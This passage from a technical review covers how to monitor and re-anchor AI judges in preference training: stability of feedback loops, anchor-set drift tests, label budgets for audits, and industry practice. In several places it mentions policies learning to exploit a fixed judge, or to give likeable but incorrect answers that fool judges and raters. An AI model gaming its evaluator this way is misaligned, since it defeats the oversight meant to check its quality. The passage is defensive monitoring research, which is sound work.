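where ‖P − ½‖ measures how far the whole table of preferences is from indifference. In the rock-paper-scissors example it is about 0.52, so with α at 0.5 the loop is certain to settle if ηλ is below 1.9. The condition is cautious, and some loops that violate it will settle too.

The researchers ran simulations with preferences based on HelpSteer, a collection of human ratings. Higher values of α or ηλ made oscillation stronger when preferences were cyclic and reduced variety when they were ordered. The simulated policies were sets of probabilities for four answers, not language models. The cycles arose because the researchers picked a rating criterion at random for each pair, so the simulations can't show how common cycles are in practice.

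The advantage of a fixed reference is consistent with Wolf and colleagues' experiment, in which restarting every round from the original policy was the most reliable choice. However, a fixed reference limits useful changes as well as harmful ones.

### What a fixed share of human data can do

*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) calculates how much fixed data would make a loop stable. In each round of the loop it analyzes, people choose one of K answers. The generative model then trains on a mixture, taking a share m from a fixed reference and the rest from the chosen answers.

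Without the fixed share, a tiny error in the reward can decide the outcome. If two kinds of answer are equally good, the model can go on giving both. If the reward for one is slightly too high, the model eventually gives only that one. Zhao and colleagues prove that the loop is stable when

m > 1 − 1/K

which is more than half when people choose between two answers, and more than three quarters when they choose among four. Choosing one answer out of K can make a kind of answer at most K times as common, and the condition requires the chosen answers' share, 1 − m, to be small enough to cancel that growth. Smaller shares may also work, since the proof shows only that this much is enough. The reference can be real data or the starting model's own output.

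The table applies their update to padding, with an AI judge choosing between two answers. Half the answers in the reference data are padded, and people don't prefer either kind. The last two columns give the share of the policy's answers that end up padded.

| Fixed share of training data | Judge prefers padding 55% of the time | Judge prefers padding 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
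| 5% | 80% | 95% |
| 20% | 60% | 81% |
| 50% | 52% | 62% |

A fixed share stops the bias from taking over completely, but some of it always remains. At 5%, even a slight bias moves the policy most of the way to padding. This model imitates chosen answers, so the figures don't carry over directly to a pipeline where people label 5% of the pairs. The table also shows that a large share can keep the policy from matching a real preference. If people really did prefer padded answers 75% of the time, a 50% share would still hold the policy at 62%.

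Developers have to maintain the share of human pairs, because a fixed number becomes a smaller part of a growing dataset. If a pipeline starts with 50,000 human pairs and adds 50,000 generated ones per round, the human share is 50% after one round, 25% after three and 9% after ten. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that a high share of generated data and a weak starting model both speed up collapse, and that errors in self-labelling tend to grow over successive rounds. Repeating the old human pairs more often keeps their share up but adds no new information.

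Old pairs, whatever their share of the training data, also can't teach the judge about faults that appeared after people labelled them. Fresh human labels can, but they don't prevent the failures in the models of Gauthier and Chen and their colleagues, where every label was already accurate. Those failures need a reward model that can represent what people want, or weaker updates and a reference that stays fixed while the policy changes.

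## Detecting drift and deciding when to collect new human labels

Fresh human labels often cost more than all of the AI judge's work, so a developer wants to buy them when the judge has stopped agreeing with people, and not much sooner. The agreement rate can fall for several reasons, which may not all call for new labels. The provider may have updated the judge, in which case going back to the old version may fix the problem. The policy may have started giving answers that the judge gets wrong. Or people's preferences may have changed since they last labelled.

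### Telling the causes apart

An anchor set is a collection of human-labeled answer pairs that the judge labels again in every round. The answers and human labels stay the same, so if the judge's choices shift by more than its usual random variation, the judge has changed.

An anchor set of old human-labeled comparisons can't be used to detect a change in the policy. If a fixed judge always prefers padded answers and the policy learns to give many more of them, the judge still makes the same choices on the anchors, so its rate of agreement with the human labels doesn't change. Detecting the problem requires human labels on the policy's latest answers.

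To find out whether people's preferences have changed, the developer has to ask people to label some of the old anchors again.

| What changed | Judge against the frozen anchor labels | Judge against new human labels on the latest answers | New human labels against the frozen ones, on the same anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge | Agreement changes | Agreement usually changes | No change |
| The policy's answers | No change | Agreement falls if the judge misjudges the new answers | No change |
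| What people want | No change | Agreement falls | Agreement falls |

Two groups of people never agree on every label, so the last column needs a baseline. The developer can get one by having two groups label the anchors at the start, which shows how often people disagree when nothing has changed.

The judge's agreement with people on the latest answers can also fall for a harmless reason. As the policy improves, its two answers to a prompt become harder to rank. If people's agreement with each other falls as much as their agreement with the judge, harder pairs are the likely cause.

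### Monitoring an anchor set

In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) studied anchor sets for a live product whose answers are scored by language models. When the average score falls, the product may have become worse or the judge may have become stricter. Li ran two tests side by side. One looked for falling quality in the judge's scores of new answers. In the other, the current judge re-scored a random one of 200 human-rated anchors after every five new answers.

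The anchor test works like a series of bets. With all scores between 0 and 1, the gap for an anchor is

g = (judge's score − human score + 1) / 2

and g₀ is its average at the start. An imaginary gambler who bets that the judge has become harsher starts with one unit of money and multiplies it after every anchor by

1 + λ · (g₀ − g)

where λ is the size of the bet, chosen from earlier anchors only. A second gambler bets on leniency, with the sign reversed. If the judge hasn't changed, these are fair bets, and a gambler's chance of ever reaching 100 units is at most 1%. Li's first dataset had five quality ratings per answer and so needed ten gamblers, which puts the chance of any false alarm at 10% or less, however long the monitoring goes on. If the judge does become harsher by 0.1, g falls by 0.05. With λ at 2 and no random noise, the money grows by 10% per anchor and passes 100 after 49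 anchors.

An ordinary significance test lacks this guarantee when it is run repeatedly. Li describes the usual industry practice as running a significance test at the 5% level on the most recent scores after every new score. In simulations where nothing changed, that practice raised a false alarm in 75% of runs on one dataset and 67% on the other, compared with 3% for the betting test.

Li then changed the judge in two realistic ways. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash raised most average scores by 0.02 to 0.07. The anchor test detected this in all 60 runs on assistant answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries, typically after about 100 anchor checks. With only 50 anchors, re-scored a quarter as often, it detected the change in 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

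The other change was an instruction to grade strictly, which lowered average scores by up to 0.15 on assistant answers and 0.23 on summaries. This also set off the alarm for falling quality. Li therefore blamed the product only if no anchor alarm followed within a set number of answers. With a wait of 300 answers, the method correctly reported a changed judge in 110 of 120 runs on assistant answers and all 120 on summaries. In half of those runs the product had also worsened, but the method isn't designed to report both changes. It reports only that the judge's scores can't be trusted until someone rechecks the judge.

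Preference training needs a slightly different version of Li's test. If a new judge adds 0.05 to every score, the winner of every pair stays the same, so a change that the test would flag may be harmless. The test can also miss a harmful change, because a judge can reverse many of its choices without changing its average score. The anchors should therefore be pairs, and the developer should compare the old and new judges' choices on each one.

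This comparison is cheap because it reuses the human labels. At a cent per label, running a new judge on 500 anchor pairs costs $5, and a pipeline that works in rounds can do this at the start of each round instead of spreading the checks out. If the old and new judges differ on 10% of pairs, about 310 anchors are enough to detect a five-point drop in agreement with people (at 5% significance and 80% power). If they differ on 20%, detecting the same drop takes about 625.

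Both of Li's alarms would miss the most worrying case for preference training, in which a policy learns to exploit a fixed judge. The judge's scores rise, so they don't trigger the alarm for falling quality, and the anchors don't change, so they don't trigger the other alarm.

### Testing the judge on each new policy

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose a small check on every new policy. The developer first collects trusted scores for some of an initial policy's answers and fits a curve f that converts the judge's score S into the expected trusted score. The curve never falls as S rises, and it can account for the answer's length. For each new policy, the developer collects another 50 to 200 trusted scores Y and calculates the residuals, Y − f(S). If they average zero, the judge's converted scores are still right on average. If the average is clearly different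 from zero, the developer either refits the curve with labels from the new policy or stops reporting quality levels based on the judge.

They tried this on about 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1 nano as the judge. The initial policy was Llama 3.3 70B. Three other policies passed: a copy with a different random seed, the same model with a new system prompt, and the larger Llama 3.1 405B. A policy designed to give confusing, unhelpful answers failed, with an average residual of −0.31 for scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The judge still ranked it last, so a developer who looked only at rankings would have missed the problem.

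In a separate test on programming problems, GPT-4o mini overrated its own answers by 0.065 on average. This is some evidence against letting a policy judge itself, at least without a check like this one.

The trusted scores in the main experiment came from GPT-5, not from people, and −0.31 is a large error. If residuals have a standard deviation of 0.2, fewer than ten labels would usually be enough to detect it, while reliably detecting an average error of about 0.056 takes 100 labels, and 0.04 takes 200. The unhelpful policy also wasn't trained to maximize the judge's scores. A policy that has learned to score well with the judge may cause smaller errors that matter more, because training favors answers with those errors.

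Passing the test doesn't make a judge safe to train against either. Suppose 30% of answers are padded, and the judge overrates those by 0.2 and underrates the rest by 0.086. The residuals average about zero, but padding still raises the policy's reward. Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking the residuals separately for answers with low, medium and high scores. When the judge is used for training, most of the labels should go to the highest-scoring answers, because training will lead the policy to produce more like them.

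The same idea works for pairs if the judge reports a probability. The developer fits a curve that converts the judge's confidence into the chance that a person will agree with its choice. Suppose the curve predicts 70% agreement on the new pairs, down from 75%, because the judge is less confident about them. If people agree with 70% of its choices, harder pairs explain the whole fall. If they agree with only 63%, harder pairs explain five points of the fall, and the other seven need another explanation. This adjustment fails if the judge is confident about pairs that people find hard.

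### How many labels an audit needs

Suppose the judge is known to agree with people on a share p₀ of pairs, and the developer wants to detect a fall to p₁. With a two-sided test at 5% significance and an 80% chance of detecting the fall, the number of human labels is

n = [ 1.96 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) ]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

For a fall from 75% to 70%, this comes to about 610.

| Fall in agreement | Human labels needed |
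|---|---|
| 75% to 73% | 3,700 |
| 75% to 70% | 610 |
| 75% to 65% | 160 |
| 75% to 60% | 70 |

These figures assume the 75% is known exactly. If the developer has to estimate it from an earlier sample of the same size, each of the two samples needs about 1,250 labels. Collecting more labels in the first audit is therefore worthwhile, since every later audit can reuse the result.

A random sample is also a poor way to find a problem that affects only one kind of answer. If agreement falls from 75% to 55% on a tenth of the pairs and stays the same on the rest, the overall rate falls by only two points, which takes about 3,700 labels to detect. A developer who suspects that kind of answer and samples only from it needs about 40. Reading a few dozen of the policy's answers before each audit is a quick way to spot kinds of answer that may need this check.

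Repeating the test every round makes a false alarm more likely here too. With a 5% test in each of ten rounds, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. A stricter threshold of 0.5% per round lowers that chance to about 5%, but raises the number of labels needed each round from 610 to about 1,025.

Li's betting method can pool the evidence from several rounds instead. A gambler starts with one unit and multiplies it by 1.2 whenever a person disagrees with the judge, and by 0.933 whenever they agree. If the true agreement rate is 75%, the bet is fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. If the rate is 70% from the start, the gambler reaches 20 units after about 470 labels on average, whichever rounds they come from. At 100 labels a round, this takes about five rounds, and longer if agreement was good at first, because the gambler tends to lose money during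 that time. Small regular audits are an economical way to detect slow drift, but they can't catch a policy that learns to fool the judge within one round.

### Maintenance in working systems

Most published routines for maintaining AI judges come from systems that evaluate recommendations, chatbots or search results, rather than from preference training, where each round changes the answers the judge has to label.

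At Netflix, language models write short explanations of why a viewer might like a title, and other models judge them before viewers see them. Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, describe the weekly check. People review about 300 explanations, with at least three raters for each, and the majority label counts as correct. The sample leans towards new titles. The judge passes if, on every measure,

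judge's score ≥ raters' average score − 2 × standard deviation of the raters' scores

If three raters match the majority 88%, 91% and 94% of the time, the judge must match it at least 85% of the time. When an unusually hard batch lowers the raters' scores, the requirement falls too, so the judge isn't penalised for items that people also find hard. But one careless rater also lowers the requirement. If the raters' rates were 80%, 90% and 97%, the judge would pass at 72%.

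The comparison is also biased in the other direction, against the judge, because each rater's vote helps decide the majority. Suppose three raters and a judge each independently make the right choice 80% of the time. Each rater matches the majority 84% of the time, but the judge matches it only 74% of the time. It would be fairer to leave out one rater at a time and compare both that rater and the judge with the majority of the others.

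Netflix also uses its judges' feedback to revise the explanations. When a judge rejects an explanation, the writing model receives the judge's reasons and tries again, up to three times. This is a mild form of optimisation against the judge, and an explanation may pass on the third attempt because it is better or because it exploits a weakness in the judge. Kong and colleagues include in each weekly sample explanations that passed at once, that passed after revision and that never passed. A preference pipeline could similarly sample answers from both early and late in a training round.

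The judges stayed within the limits in every week of a five-week live test, so the automatic retuning that a failure would trigger has never run. In the weekly reviews, raters still found explanations that met every written criterion but were confusing, and comparisons between stand-up specials with similar tags but very different cultural contexts. The agreement figures didn't reveal these problems because the guidelines that raters and judges both followed didn't cover them. When such a pattern recurs, Netflix's writing experts revise the guidelines and retune the judges to match.

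Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, tested when to retune a judge by rewriting its prompt using recent human ratings. Their judges rated 500 turns of customer-service chat for bias, toxicity and personalisation on a five-point scale. In some tests, the mix of good and bad turns changed abruptly after turn 214. One policy retuned the judge at fixed points that grew further apart. The other retuned it whenever its average error over the last 20 or 50 ratings passed a threshold.

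The most sensitive trigger, with 20 ratings and the lower threshold, did best. Its average error was 0.49 with one rewriting method, compared with 0.59 on the fixed schedule, and 0.47 with another, compared with 0.53. It also retuned more often, which uses more resources. The tests were small, and no rewriting method was best for both judges.

Retuning had a side effect that matters more for preference training. Before the change, one method cut a judge's error by 58% compared with its original prompt, but immediately after the change, the retuned judge did 12% worse than the original prompt would have. Kleinkop and colleagues suggest that it had become too specialised in the earlier conversations. A preference judge retuned on one round's labels could have the same problem with the next round's answers, so it makes sense to keep the old judge and compare both on the first new human labels.

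A quick trigger also depends on quick feedback, and here every turn immediately received an accurate human rating. If people deliver labels weekly, an alarm based on the last 20 ratings can still be a week late, and a developer might do better to pause training until the labels arrive.

### When to re-anchor

Re-anchoring means collecting fresh human labels and refitting the judge, the reward model or the statistical correction to them. The evidence supports doing so after certain events, as well as on a regular schedule.

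One such event is the arrival of a new kind of prompt. Agreement on one subject doesn't reliably predict agreement on another. GPT-3.5's labels were right on 78% of pairs for open questions and 48% for multiple-choice ones. Li also found that the same strict instruction changed scores much more on summaries than on assistant answers. Results like these suggest, but don't directly show, that agreement on existing prompts is also a poor guide to agreement in a new language. A general audit will include too few of the new prompts to measure this well. If a new language makes up 5% of prompts, a sample of 600 pairs includes about 30 in that language, and the agreement rate on 30 pairs has a margin of error of about 15 points. The developer needs a separate sample of perhaps 150 pairs, labeled by people who speak the language well.

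A new version of the judge requires less human work. The developer can run it on the anchor set and on the calibration subsets from recent rounds, which show how it handles newer kinds of answer. If it agrees with the human labels at least as often as the old version did, the developer needs no new labels beyond the usual audit. The developer still has to refit any statistical correction, because the new version will make different mistakes. Developers should avoid using the anchors to write the judge's prompt, because agreement with labels the judge has learned from can overstate its accuracy on other answers. A statistical correction needs human labels the judge hasn't learned from for the same reason.

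It is harder to say what should happen when the policy becomes as capable as the judge. Kenton and colleagues' policy overtook its judge before its own accuracy declined, but Wang's results suggest that the judge's ability matters more than its lead over the policy, so being overtaken may not have caused the decline. Once the policy overtakes the judge, though, statistical correction can at best halve the number of human labels needed to measure the policy's accuracy. Developers can watch for this without preference labels by giving the policy and the judge the same questions with known answers. When the policy's score reaches the judge's, they should audit the judge at once and look for a stronger one.

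The clearest reason to collect new human labels is that the judge's scores rise but people see no improvement. Nie and colleagues' reward model strongly preferred a version of their chat model that then lost user engagement, and Zhou's judge accepted more and more answers without any gain in accuracy. Checking for this takes fairly few human labels because the developer only has to know whether people prefer the new policy to the old one. If the judge puts the new policy's win rate at 60%, about 190 human comparisons are enough to distinguish that from no improvement. When people see no improvement, more training on the same judge's labels is hard to justify. The developer should then collect new labels on the answers whose scores rose most, and on some random pairs to avoid biasing the estimate of how often the judge agrees with people.

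Questions of value need a different kind of re-anchoring. Suppose people divide 60 to 40 over how blunt an answer should be. A majority of a three-person panel will pick the minority's choice 35% of the time, and two such panels will disagree on 46% of pairs. If a developer relabelled these anchors with a new panel, people would seem to have changed their minds even if they hadn't. Collecting more pairs with one label each doesn't show which individual questions are contested. The developer needs many raters on fewer pairs, and should record how they divided as well as which answer won.

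In *SAGE*, Le, Lu and colleagues (2026) use disagreement between raters as a sign of possible problems with the guidelines. Their judge rates how well LinkedIn's search results match a query, and experts on the product team label a few hundred examples for it to follow. When those experts keep disagreeing about one type of query, the team works out whether someone misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines don't cover the case. If the case isn't covered, the team debates the answer and writes it down. This works because LinkedIn is entitled to decide what counts as a good search result. On a moral or political question, a written ruling would make the labels more consistent by choosing a side. The agreement rate would rise, but the judge's ratings would match the views of people on the other side no better than before.

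### Where human labels fail

All these checks treat human labels as the standard, but Le and colleagues found mistakes even in their experts' labels. When the judge disagreed with an expert, someone read the judge's reasoning, which often included a detail from a long job advertisement or profile that the expert had missed. Correcting the experts' mistakes raised the judge's agreement with the labels from 0.67 to 0.71 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Three later changes to the guidelines and the judge's scoring raised it to 0.77.

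Correcting labels this way needs care, because people re-examine only the cases where the judge disagreed with the expert. Suppose there are two possible labels, and experts are right 90% of the time and the judge 80%, independently. They agree on 74% of items. If reviewers correct every label where the expert was wrong and the judge was right, agreement rises to 82%. This is only slightly above the judge's true accuracy, because the 2% of items that both got wrong still count as agreement. But if reviewers also adopt the judge's label in a third of the disagreements where the expert was right, agreement rises to 88%, which overstates the judge's accuracy by eight percentage points. Hiding which label came from the judge would reduce the risk of overstatement, as would re-examining a random sample of the items on which they agreed.

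Raters may also copy their labels from a chatbot, especially if they are paid by the label. Suppose independent raters agree with the judge on 70% of pairs, and chatbots agree with it on 90%. If a quarter of the labels are copied, the audit will show 75% agreement. That would hide the five-point fall that the 610 labels were meant to detect, and buying more labels from the same raters wouldn't help. A rater who agrees with the judge much more often than with other raters may be copying. Over 100 pairs, the difference between 90% and 70% is too large to be luck, although a very careful rater could also show a smaller gap. Labels from a supervised group would give a cleaner comparison.

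Banning AI help altogether could make the labels worse. In the Skywork experiment, human checking improved the reward model far more when annotators had search engines, code execution and AI assistants. Tools that help raters check claims are useful, but an audit loses its value when a model similar to the judge makes the choice for them, because the two models may share the mistakes the audit is supposed to find.

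People can also prefer an answer that is wrong. In the Tencent experiment with GPT-3.5's labels, annotators tended to prefer the trained policy's answers to the starting model's, but the same annotators found fewer of the trained policy's answers satisfactory. The result therefore depended on which question they were asked. A preference label records which answer someone liked better, so a policy trained on such labels, whether from people or an AI judge, can learn to give likeable answers instead of correct ones. LinkedIn's experts missed details in long documents, and raters may likewise miss a false statement in a long answer.

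Fresh preference labels can't correct this fault, because the same answers may also mislead human raters. Developers have to ask raters separately whether each answer is correct, and give them the time and sources to find out. That costs far more than a dollar a label, so most developers could afford it for only a small part of an audit. The best candidates are confident answers to factual questions on which the judge and ordinary raters agree, because none of the other checks would send those to an expert.
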